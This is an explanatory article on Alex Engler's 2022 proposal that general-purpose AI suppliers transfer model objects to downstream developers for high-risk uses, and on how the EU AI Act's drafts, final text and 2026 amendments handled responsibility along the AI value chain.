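# Alex Engler's proposal to regulate general-purpose AI by handing over the model

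## The EU's draft rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to autumn 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and over the next eighteen months the member states' governments argued about how to treat general-purpose AI models, among other things. These models, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. A company that sells such a model often does not know what its customers will build with it, and the customers often know little about how it works. The governments had to decide which of the two, the seller or the customer, should be responsible for complying with the law.

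Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington and an associate fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, joined the debate in November 2022 with the essay *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. He proposed that a developer selling a general-purpose model for uses such as hiring or medicine should have to hand over the model itself to the company building the application, which would then carry the legal duties.

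### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission built its proposal around what an AI system is for. It would ban a handful of practices, place demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems, and require little of other systems beyond some transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), the Commission defended this approach as proportionate because the law would burden companies only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

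Engler and Andrea Renda explained in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that a system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device or a lift, or its "intended purpose" could be on a list annexed to the Act. The list included biometric identification, critical infrastructure, access to education, employment and some government uses.

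Nearly all the duties then fell on the provider, meaning whoever developed an AI system, or had one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or for free. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, meet standards for its training and testing data, write technical documentation, keep records, give users instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. Before releasing it, the provider also had to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met these requirements. Under internal control, the provider did this itself, by verifying its own quality management, checking the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirming that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after release matched the documentation. Some systems instead needed certification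 by an outside body. Finally, the provider had to enter the system in an EU-wide database.

The draft used "user" in an odd sense, to mean the organisation that runs the system, such as an employer with a program for sorting job applications. The applicants had no role in the scheme. Users had much lighter duties than providers. They had to follow the instructions, keep records and watch for serious malfunctions.

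Under Article 28 of the proposal, however, a company further down the chain took on the provider's duties if it put an existing system on the market under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or made a "substantial modification", roughly a change that affects whether the system still complies. Engler and Renda read this to mean that if a company merely rebranded a high-risk system, both it and the original provider had to meet the requirements, but if it repurposed or substantially modified the system, it replaced the original provider. The original provider had some influence over which changes counted as substantial, because its conformity assessment specified them in advance.

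Engler and Renda concluded that developers of general-purpose models would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the Act's oversight, even though the text nowhere exempted them. GPT-3, for example, had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so it could not be high-risk, and the high-risk requirements would not have applied to OpenAI, even though it was a provider. A customer who bought such a model would normally fine-tune it (train it further on more specific data). This would probably count as a substantial modification and make the customer the provider of any resulting high-risk system. Selling only access to the model over the internet would not trigger the requirements either.

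Such models already existed when the Commission wrote its proposal. As Claire Boine and David Rolnick point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months earlier. They attribute the gap in the proposal to path dependence, saying that the Commission kept to the purpose-based approach it had settled on in a White Paper of February 2020, under the influence of academic debates from the years before.

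The requirements still applied when a company put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, but they applied to that company. Whether it could meet them depended a good deal on how it had obtained the model.

### Three ways to obtain a model

In 2022 companies usually sold access to their models through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program uses another. The downstream developer, the company building the application, sends inputs over the internet and receives the model's outputs, while the model stays on its maker's computers. The developer can therefore build on the model and observe how it responds, but cannot inspect its internals or alter it directly. The maker usually charges by volume and may cap the number of requests, which also limits testing. Engler and Renda noted an emerging exception, in which OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune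 a model through the API without having a copy of it.

Alternatively, the maker can privately sell or lease the model object, which is the trained model as a file. The downstream developer can run the model, test it as often as it likes, examine its workings and retrain it. Engler and Renda gave the example of a bank that fine-tunes a general language model on its own customer service documents, which may produce a better chatbot than the bank could get through an API. The model object doesn't include the training code or training data, so the buyer still depends on the seller's documentation to learn what went into the model.

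With open release, the maker publishes the model itself for anyone to download. Downstream developers, academics, competitors and hobbyists all gain the same technical freedom as a private buyer. They do not need to negotiate access with the maker, but they may have nobody to ask for missing information. Unlike the operator of an API, the maker cannot later cut off anyone who misuses the model. Even when the download is free, some models need so much computing hardware that few organisations can train or adapt them.

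In *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes a hiring case in which API access causes trouble. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and summarises them with a language model that it reaches through company B's API. To improve the summaries, A fine-tunes the model on samples from earlier applicants. This is a high-risk use. If A counts as the provider, it must document how the model was built and what data went into it, but it probably lacks that information. If B counts as the provider, it must test for a use it has probably never heard of, without having seen A's fine-tuning data. Mozilla concluded that the two should share the duties. Handing A the model object would let it test the model thoroughly in its own recruitment process, but A would still need B to tell it about the original training data.

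### The Council's drafts

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of the member states' governments, then amend them and must agree on a common text. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and the country holding it writes the Council's compromise drafts. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held the presidency in succession, and each took a different approach to general-purpose AI.

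In a Council of the EU progress report on the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency reasoned that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a product built on it complies, so anyone who gives the system an intended purpose and markets it for that purpose should count as the provider. Several member states were already concerned about placing most duties on providers, because the boundaries between companies in the supply chain were often unclear.

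The draft itself, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), followed a week later, on 29 November 2021. Under its new Article 52a, placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service or using it would not by itself trigger any requirement. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), applied this to both open-source and proprietary systems.

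Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. The Brussels Privacy Hub, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, said it excluded all general-purpose systems from the Act. Engler and Renda thought it merely spelled out what already followed from the Commission's text, and they seem to be right. A model without an intended purpose was already outside the high-risk category before Slovenia changed the draft, and a company that gave such a model a high-risk purpose still had to meet all the requirements afterwards.

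France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. In February it proposed deleting Article 28, and a later draft explained more clearly that a substantial modification would create a new AI system, while the provider of the old one would keep its legal status. In May it also deleted Article 52a. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) replaced it with requirements on general-purpose systems themselves whenever they "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them.

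The requirements covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not the record-keeping and human oversight also required of high-risk systems. The provider had to carry out a conformity assessment by internal control, though it could skip verifying its quality management system, and had to keep its documentation available to national authorities for ten years. It also had to cooperate with companies building high-risk systems on top of its system and give them the information they needed to comply, with protection "as appropriate" for trade secrets. These obligations applied whether or not the customer would fine-tune the model.

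Because general-purpose systems lack an intended purpose, the French drafters had their providers substitute "possible use" in high-risk systems wherever the requirements referred to intended purpose. Almost any general-purpose model could end up in some high-risk product, so Engler and Renda expected the rule to cover practically all of them. The rule would also regulate two companies in the chain, where the Commission's version regulated one. The maker of the general-purpose system would have its own set of duties, and the provider of the high-risk product would have the full set.

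The same rule covered open-source models, because the French definition included general-purpose systems however their provider placed them on the market, "including as open source software". Uploading a model to a public website could therefore be enough for the requirements to apply. Engler criticized this that August.

The draft rules exempted two kinds of provider. The first was companies with fewer than 250 employees and an annual turnover below €50 million, regardless of how powerful or widely used their models were. The second was providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of statistically significant misuse had to take all necessary measures to stop it. This second exemption seemed easy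 to claim but hard to keep for a popular model. Engler and Renda observed that it favoured companies with an API over open-source developers, who cannot disable a customer's access.

The Czech presidency, which began in July 2022, kept general-purpose systems within the Act but put off deciding what their providers would have to do. It proposed that the Commission adapt the requirements later through an implementing act, a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. The definition of a general-purpose system in the draft it circulated on 19 October 2022, as quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, was almost word for word the French one and still covered open-source software. A provider could still avoid the obligations by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. Mozilla thought this exemption brought the Council back close to the Commission's original position,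 because large model makers could disclaim responsibility and leave smaller companies downstream to comply. Mozilla was willing to let the Commission settle some details, but only under a clear mandate, because it feared that the companies with the most money for lobbying would otherwise shape the result out of public view. The Council kept the implementing act in its final position that December.

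### The American paper

In October 2022 the US government sent its own objections to selected officials in some EU capitals and at the Commission in a "non-paper", an unofficial document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone to it. Euractiv obtained a copy and reported in *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) that the document repeated many of the ideas, and much of the wording, of comments the Americans had sent to EU lawmakers in March. Euractiv also noted that the leading providers of general-purpose AI were large American companies.

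Much of the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) concerned other matters, such as a narrower definition of AI and a right of appeal for companies that thought their systems were wrongly classed as high-risk. On general-purpose AI, it made three requests. First, the EU should separate the responsibilities and liability of a model's original maker from those of the companies that use the model to build high-risk systems. Second, the EU should reconsider the duties in Articles 4a and 4b, the core of the French scheme. The paper argued that suppliers often cannot see how or where their customers use a model, and that making every supplier carry out the Act's risk management would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Third, the EU should remove the relevant provisions if they were meant to force suppliers to share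 trade secrets or other intellectual property with other providers, and clarify them if they were not; suppliers should be compensated for any disclosure.

Engler was probably thinking of this paper when he wrote that he was not encouraging no regulation of general-purpose AI, as one of the "unofficial policies" of the United States did. Euractiv likewise summed up the American request as a broader exemption. The paper itself is milder. In it, the US government asked for a different division of duties and never said that the makers of general-purpose models should have none. The US government and Engler agreed that the maker of a model sees too little of what its customers do with it to manage the risks for them. Engler concluded that the maker should pass the model and its documentation down the chain, whereas the Americans were wary even of the draft's much weaker duty to share information.

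## From exempting open-source models to requiring transfer, August to November 2022

Engler published two texts on general-purpose AI before his November essay. In August he argued that the EU should not regulate the open release of AI models. In September he and Andrea Renda, who headed CEPS's research on the digital economy, examined the AI value chain, the sequence of organisations that develop an AI system and put it into use. They asked which of these organisations could comply with the Act. In November he first called for requiring suppliers to hand over their models.

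### The case for leaving open release alone

Engler made the August argument in a Brookings commentary, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He accepted that the Council had reasons to worry about general-purpose models, which were becoming more capable and harder to understand, and which some companies offered only through APIs. But he objected that the French draft regulated a model as soon as someone published it. The Commission's original proposal already covered any high-risk use of an open model, so he thought regulating the release as well would add little safety and would discourage people from releasing models.

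Fear of liability would be the main deterrent for open-source developers. Regulators in different member states might read the rules differently, and a company whose product had caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the open-source developers whose model it had used. The draft exempted models used only for research, but open-source developers mostly want to build things that people use. They also could not rely on excluding high-risk uses, because they cannot control how people use a model after downloading it. Engler did not discuss the exemption for small and medium-sized firms, which might have covered some of the groups he wanted to protect. In September, he and Renda addressed this by arguing that developers might be unsure whether they qualified for the exemptions.

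He also feared that the rule would concentrate power in large technology companies. A leading model could cost many millions of dollars to train. Google and OpenAI had published earlier models, but Engler expected companies to publish fewer as models became more commercially valuable. That left a handful of non-commercial projects, such as the research collective EleutherAI and the language model Bloom. More than 900 researchers had worked on Bloom, which covered 46 human languages. Because they had trained it on a French government supercomputer, it was especially exposed to EU law.

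Open models also allowed research that closed ones did not. Researchers had used them to study how bias attaches to particular words, to compare how reliably models write code, and to measure the carbon cost of AI. Engler argued that such knowledge also helps outsiders examine companies' closed systems. Brookings disclosed that Google was a general, unrestricted donor and said that donations had not influenced the article.

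The article set off an argument on Twitter, which VentureBeat reported. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, pointed out that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She wrote that the law could perhaps forbid commercial products based on poorly documented models, but individuals could still download a model and flood the internet with toxic content. Engler replied that he wanted to exempt the act of publishing a model, not the model itself. He said the draft's requirements would not stop companies from selling models through APIs, so they would lead to more companies like OpenAI and fewer open alternatives. He added that developers could release their models outside the EU, and that a well-built model could do as much damage in malicious hands as a bad one. His reply did not address Bender's point about documentation, which testing a downloaded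 model cannot replace.

Alek Tarkowski (2022), director of strategy at the digital policy group Open Future, objected on a mailing list that the article showed why open source was valuable but not why it should go unregulated, beyond the usual claim that regulation stifles innovation. This understates Engler's argument that the Act would still cover harmful uses. But Tarkowski also asked which features of open-source development would solve the problems the regulation was meant to address, and the article's only answer, a partial one, was that outsiders can examine an open model. Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* later favoured a compromise from the Mozilla Foundation, under which open models would be exempt if their developers published the information that downstream companies needed to comply. Open Future argued that the developers already had this information.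 The compromise would meet Bender's objection about documentation, but not the one about malicious use.

### Seven kinds of value chain

The September paper by Engler and Renda also covered commercial models. They thought the Commission had imagined a simple chain in which one company builds an AI system and another uses it, and they described seven arrangements that occur in practice.

| Type | Arrangement | Example |
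|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company develops a system for its own use | A warehouse company's program for assigning tasks to workers |
| 2 | A contractor develops a system for a client | Fraud detection built into a bank's software |
| 3 | A company sells access to its system through an application or API | A commercial facial recognition service |
| 4 | A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's data | Software for setting college tuition prices |
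| 5 | A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from its users | Voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa |
| 6 | One developer trains a model and another fine-tunes it | A general chatbot retrained on insurance information |
| 7 | A developer combines several systems into one | Software that monitors students during exams |

Type 3, which they called restricted access, is straightforward if the seller has a particular use in mind. The seller of a facial recognition service, for example, knows what it is selling, controls the system and counts as its provider. But a customer may put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use that the seller never planned for. The customer then has to show that the whole system complies, but can't inspect the model.

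In type 6, the second developer holds the model object, so Engler and Renda found it more reasonable for that developer to take on the provider's duties. They did not think all value chains could work this way. In type 4, for instance, the vendor controls the code and the customer controls the data, and neither may be able to assess the finished system alone.

To decide who should be responsible, Engler and Renda used the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in 1970. As they put it, the law should place responsibility on whoever can most effectively identify, assess and reduce a risk. With AI, the company best placed to detect a danger to safety or fundamental rights may not be the one best placed to reduce it, since the developer knows the model and the customer knows how it is used. Engler and Renda therefore wanted the companies to share information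 and the division of duties to depend on the circumstances.

### What the September paper recommended

Their first recommendation was to discourage API access for high-risk uses. They wrote that in most cases a company relying on an API would find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet the Act's requirements, even if the French rules for suppliers also applied. Still, they said the Act "should not ban API access". It could warn downstream developers that they were taking on a serious legal risk. It could also require suppliers to collaborate with those developers before the product went on sale and while it was in use, or encourage suppliers, as a best practice, to sell or transfer the model object with extensive documentation.

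Engler and Renda also proposed "soft commitments" for suppliers. A supplier would say which uses it had planned for, which it considered unsafe, and how customers could reduce the risks. It could also adopt a voluntary code of conduct, covering only what a supplier could reasonably know before its customers had built anything. Despite the name, one option was to require suppliers to list the uses they had envisaged.

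They repeated the August position on open source and made it more precise. The exemption would cover publishing the entire model object for download under an open-source licence, but not offering free access through an API. Anyone who used the model for a high-risk purpose would become the sole provider of the resulting system. But they doubted that this would work when a model needed massive hardware to train or adapt, and suggested that smaller firms might rely on outside audits of large open-source systems.

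The remaining recommendations were to discourage type 4 software for high-risk uses, to clarify who counts as the provider in less obvious cases, and to adopt a European Parliament proposal on the duties of users. That proposal would make users responsible for competent human oversight and for telling people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, helped fund the paper. On 25 October the institute published an open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), in which civil society groups asked for "ex-ante obligations", duties that apply before anything goes wrong, on the providers of general-purpose systems. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), the ten signatories argued that these few providers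 all had ample resources, and that responsibility should follow control, resources and capabilities. The institute so wanted firmer duties on providers than the paper had recommended.

### The November argument

In November Engler wrote that he thought the French draft's requirements for general-purpose models would not achieve their aim of making those models safe to build on. Customers might use the same language model to search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect toxic speech, and its developer could not guarantee that it would be accurate and unbiased in every use. Good design also could not settle whether somebody should build a particular application at all. The rules would also burden models used only for trivial things, such as recommending clothes.

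This is a good reason not to rely on the supplier alone, but a weaker reason to leave the supplier without duties, because Engler conceded that a developer "can broadly improve the function of its model". Better testing before a model reaches fifty customers may benefit all of them, though each still has to test its own product.

Engler next argued that a company making a decision with an AI model should have everything it needs to scrutinise that decision. A developer that holds the model object can devise its own performance measures, use other AI models to probe for failures, remove parts of the model (pruning) or alter it in almost any other way. These things are harder and sometimes impossible through an API, and usage fees discourage routine large-scale testing.

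He concluded that a developer who wants to sell a general-purpose model for high-risk uses should have to transfer the model object, along with documentation about the data and training process. He named hiring, medical applications, educational software and financial services as examples. Suppliers might prefer APIs, which let them keep charging for access and protect their intellectual property, but he did not think lawmakers should defer to that preference when so much was at stake for the people affected. A supplier could avoid handing over its model by staying out of these markets. He did not explain what a supplier would have to do if a customer used an API for hiring anyway.

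Once the downstream developer had the model and its documentation, it could "fully bear responsibility" for the system. The transfer was supposed to give the developer the knowledge it had lacked, making it what the September paper calls the cheapest cost avoider. Regulators would then have one company to deal with, and suppliers would be free of the duties in the French draft.

Engler also wanted the rule to cover every pre-trained model in a high-risk use, general-purpose or not. That way, lawmakers would not need to define general-purpose AI, a category he considered vague and still changing. But they would have to define "pre-trained" and decide what counts as possessing a model.

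Engler had gone well beyond the position he took with Renda six weeks earlier. In September, he and Renda wanted only to encourage transfer, as one of two ways to discourage API access. In November, he made it a condition of selling a model for high-risk use, which comes close to the ban on API access that he and Renda had rejected. His November proposal no longer included the other option, a duty on suppliers to collaborate with their customers for as long as the product was in use. Engler still wrote of "encouraging" transfer in places, but he said that suppliers "should have to" do it for high-risk uses.

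### A CV-screening tool under the two schemes

Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants against a job description and gives recruiters a shortlist. The tool uses a large company's language model through an API. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under either scheme the firm is the provider of the tool and has to show that it complies.

Under the French draft, the large company would also have duties. It would have to manage the risks of hiring and other possible high-risk uses, register the model in the EU database, and give the software firm the information it needed. It could still keep the model behind the API. If the company had excluded all high-risk uses in good faith, it would not have these duties, and the firm would be using the model against the company's instructions.

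Under Engler's rule, the large company would have to either give up the hiring market or hand over the model object with its documentation. If it handed them over, it would have no further responsibility for how the firm used the model. The firm would have to run the model, test it, and answer for any discrimination it caused.

A transfer would give the firm better evidence and more control, but some of the most direct tests for discrimination need only an affordable API. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a checklist for this kind of tool in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). Some of the evidence they suggest does not require having the model. A firm can compare the scores of different demographic groups, or remove an item from a CV and see whether the score changes. With an open model, it can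 also analyse more directly which features drive a score. Punzi and colleagues also warn that a supplier's updates or API outages may make scores inconsistent, which the firm could avoid by running its own fixed copy.

The example also shows a gap in Engler's reasoning. He wanted the company making the decision to have all the information. Here the employer decides whom to interview, but the model would go to the software firm, and the employer would still receive only a finished tool.

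If the firm instead built its tool on an openly released model, it would already have the model object, so open release automatically meets this part of the transfer rule. The rule would therefore make open models more attractive for high-risk uses. But open release does not automatically provide the documentation, as Bender argued in August. Lawmakers could also adopt the transfer rule without the exemption for open release, by requiring commercial suppliers to transfer their models while still imposing duties on people who publish models for free. Or they could exempt publishers without applying the transfer rule to APIs.

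### Misuse and missing details

Engler used the term "proliferation harms" for the harm people do with easily available models outside commerce, such as making non-consensual pornography and other deepfakes, harassing people, or spreading disinformation. He did not think the French draft would prevent these harms, because anyone with a well-designed language model could retrain it on posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. But he admitted that his own plan did not address them either, and would probably make them "mildly worse" by transferring more models. He did not say why the effect would be mild. A private buyer, unlike an anonymous downloader, can sign a contract, but each additional copy gives somebody another chance to leak or steal the model.

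He thought no intervention at the level of the model could prevent proliferation harms, so governments should rely on content moderation by online platforms and on laws like the EU's Digital Services Act. He qualified this in February 2023 in Brookings' *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, which described several ways a developer could limit misuse, including filtering the training data, checking outputs, and monitoring users and suspending repeat offenders. He thought these might be moderately effective together, though determined people would get around them. A supplier that hands over its model can still filter the training data beforehand, but it can no longer monitor or suspend users, so the transfer rule would give up some of the protection he now considered worthwhile.

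Engler also left practical questions unanswered in the November essay. He and Renda had worried about models that need massive hardware, but he did not say what a small firm should do with a model it could not afford to run. His proposal would let suppliers lease models as well as sell them, but he did not say whether a copy running on the supplier's own computers would count as a transfer. He did not say whether suppliers would have to send out updates, or whether a firm that had fine-tuned an old version would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing. He expected suppliers to object on trade-secret grounds, but he proposed no confidentiality terms or limits on use.

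Defects that only the original developer can fix are harder to fit into the scheme. If the CV-screening firm finds a bias that comes from the original training data, it may be able to reduce the bias by fine-tuning, but it cannot remove the cause without the data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Engler would still make the firm fully responsible and would not require the supplier to help. The collaboration duty he and Renda had suggested in September would have covered this case.

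By February 2023 Engler had softened the proposal. In the Brookings commentary he wrote that sharing the model "may be" the best case. As a compromise, he suggested that suppliers could keep their models but give customers more ways to test them, at a lower price or for free. He also thought it reasonable to require commercial developers of the largest models to share information and manage the risk of misuse. This time Brookings disclosed that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, supported the programme where he worked.

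## What EU lawmakers adopted and rejected, December 2022 to 2026

### The Council's position

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a few weeks after Engler's essay appeared, and did not include a transfer rule. The governments had largely finished drafting when the essay came out, so they may never have considered the idea. They kept the Czech plan for a later implementing act, and required the Commission to consult and carry out an impact assessment first. They also kept the French draft's duty to share information with downstream companies, and its exemptions for smaller firms and for suppliers that ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the Council's text beside those of the Commission and Parliament.

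A supplier could have met all of these duties while keeping its model behind an API. But Parliament had not yet settled its position when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its members spent the following months deciding what to do about such models.

### Parliament's leaked draft

The *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* of 14 April 2023, a draft leaked from Parliament's negotiations, came closer to Engler's idea than any other text in the Act's history. It called general-purpose AI models "foundational models". Before releasing such a model, its developer would have been required by Article 28b, among other duties, to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, examine the training data for bias, test the model throughout development, write documentation for downstream companies, and register the model in the EU database.

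Paragraph 5 also required developers that offered a model as a service, for example through an API, to keep cooperating with a downstream developer for as long as that developer used the service. A supplier could avoid this duty by transferring the "training model", along with extensive information about the datasets and the development process, or by restricting the service. Either way, the downstream developer had to be able to comply with the Act without further help.

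Engler's November essay would have required a supplier to transfer its model in order to sell it for high-risk use, whereas the draft let a supplier keep its model if it preferred to cooperate indefinitely. Under the draft, a transfer ended only the continuing cooperation, and the supplier kept its other duties under Article 28b. The clause therefore resembles the essay less than it does the September paper, in which Engler and Renda suggested either collaboration or transfer with extensive documentation.

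There is better evidence that Parliament's drafters knew the September paper. Under Article 58 of the draft, the planned AI Office would give guidance on how the Act applied to the "ever evolving typology of AI value chains" and what this meant for each company's accountability. Engler and Renda had requested this guidance in almost the same words. Somebody working on the draft very probably took the phrase from their paper, or from someone quoting it, and the transfer clause may have come the same way. But the match does not show who proposed either passage, or that the November essay persuaded anyone. The draft left out the obligation to transfer, which was the new part of that essay.

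The drafters also ignored Engler's advice on open release. Article 28b applied however a developer distributed its model, including "through open source". Developers would have to let downstream companies use the model only after they supplied their contact details, a copy of an identity document and a promise to follow EU law. They would then have to check samples of how those companies were using it. An API operator can do this when customers sign up, but a developer who publishes a model for anonymous download cannot.

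### The case for duties on developers

That same month, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, published a policy brief opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. The institute's Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led the work with researchers including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief.

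They argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, which spread to many applications and which the companies building those applications cannot effectively reduce. They held that the developer should answer for its choices of training data and design, since it could otherwise profit from downstream uses of its model while avoiding responsibility for them. They particularly objected to letting developers avoid responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer, because downstream companies would then be responsible for all the risks without the "resources, access, and ability" to deal with them.

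Engler's rule would give downstream companies access to the model. A small firm would still lack the money and staff to evaluate a large model, and no downstream company can choose the model's original training data. But Kak and her colleagues understated what downstream companies can do, since the maker of a CV-screening tool can find and reduce some bias itself. Both points support giving duties to the model's developer as well as the downstream company, which Engler had wanted to avoid.

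### What Parliament adopted in June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its file on the *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the adopted amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the transfer clause had moved from Article 28b to recital 60f. A recital explains a law's purpose and can help courts interpret it, but does not create duties by itself. Parliament still regarded transfer as a good reason to end cooperation, but no longer gave the idea binding force.

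The binding text required more than documentation but stopped short of requiring developers to hand over the model. Under Article 28(2), when a company turned an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider had to supply the technical documentation and any "technical access or other assistance" the company needed to comply. Parliament extended this to developers whose models were directly integrated into a high-risk system. In the April draft, suppliers had to help only if they could do so without compromising their trade secrets. The adopted article allowed trade secrets to be disclosed if the companies first took steps to keep them confidential, but a recital kept the more protective wording.

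Parliament also tried to help small firms that could not negotiate with large suppliers. Under Article 28a, an unfair contract term would not bind a small or medium-sized company or start-up if the supplier had imposed it unilaterally. Unfair terms included those that excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence or gave the supplier the sole right to decide whether its documentation met the contract. Engler had not dealt with bargaining power. His rule would have entitled the customer to the model, but the supplier could still have set the price and terms.

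The law firm Sidley concluded in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* that a company offering a model through an API and the customer building on it would probably both count as providers. Parliament dropped the identity checks from the April draft but kept the duties on open models. Open Future noted when the responsible committees adopted their report that an exemption for open-source components did not cover foundation models.

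### The final Act

The Council and Parliament then had to agree on a common text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They instead proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets with information such as intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the negotiators agreed on a reduced set of them in December.

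The final Act, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It contains neither the recital on transfer nor the article on unfair contract terms. Article 96 keeps part of the request for guidance by requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

The Act gives the developer of a general-purpose model duties as soon as it places the model on the EU market, whether through an API, as a download or in some other way. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they do not depend on whether anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 53, the developer must:

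- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Annex XII sets out the minimum information that downstream companies must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The documentation must also help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with the Act. Annex XI, the list for the authorities, is longer and includes the developer's methods for detecting bias in the training data, which Annex XII does not mention. The maker of a CV-screening tool would have good reason to want this information, but would have to argue that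 it could not comply with the Act without it.

Open-source developers received part of the exemption Engler had sought. They need not prepare the documentation for the authorities or for downstream companies if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Requiring the summary partly answers Bender's objection that only those who collect the data can document it, but it may not be detailed enough for a company that has to prove its hiring tool is fair.

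The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The last duty does not forbid developers from transferring a model to customers, but each copy a customer holds makes theft harder to prevent.

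Article 25 governs relations between the companies once a high-risk use is involved, and it treats models and finished systems differently. If a company buys a general-purpose chatbot and markets it as a tool for screening CVs, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Paragraph 2 then requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate and give "reasonably expected technical access". If the company instead builds its own tool on a language model it reaches through an API, the model is a component of that tool. Paragraph 4 then requires the company and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

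In both cases the amount of access depends on what the law requires of the downstream company. This follows part of Engler's reasoning, that a company cannot take responsibility for a system it cannot examine. But lawmakers did not accept his conclusion that the downstream company must have the model, or that the supplier's duties should end once that company has it.

### Guidelines and a code of practice

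The Commission confirmed this division of duties in its guidelines of July 2025. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. If the maker of the CV tool received a copy of a model and fine-tuned it, it would be responsible for its tool, while the original developer would usually remain responsible for the underlying model. A transfer therefore does not shift all the duties to the downstream company, although Engler had wanted it to.

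A group of independent experts also gave the Commission a voluntary code of practice that month. Developers that sign it promise to document their models on a standard form and to answer further requests from downstream companies, normally within 14 days. Under the code, those companies can put questions to the developer after the sale, which Engler's November proposal did not provide for, but they are not entitled to a copy of the model.

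The regulator has a stronger right to examine models than the customer does. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how developers must provide this access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

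### The 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Lawmakers mainly wanted to simplify compliance and to postpone the high-risk requirements, for which technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, and they strengthened Article 25.

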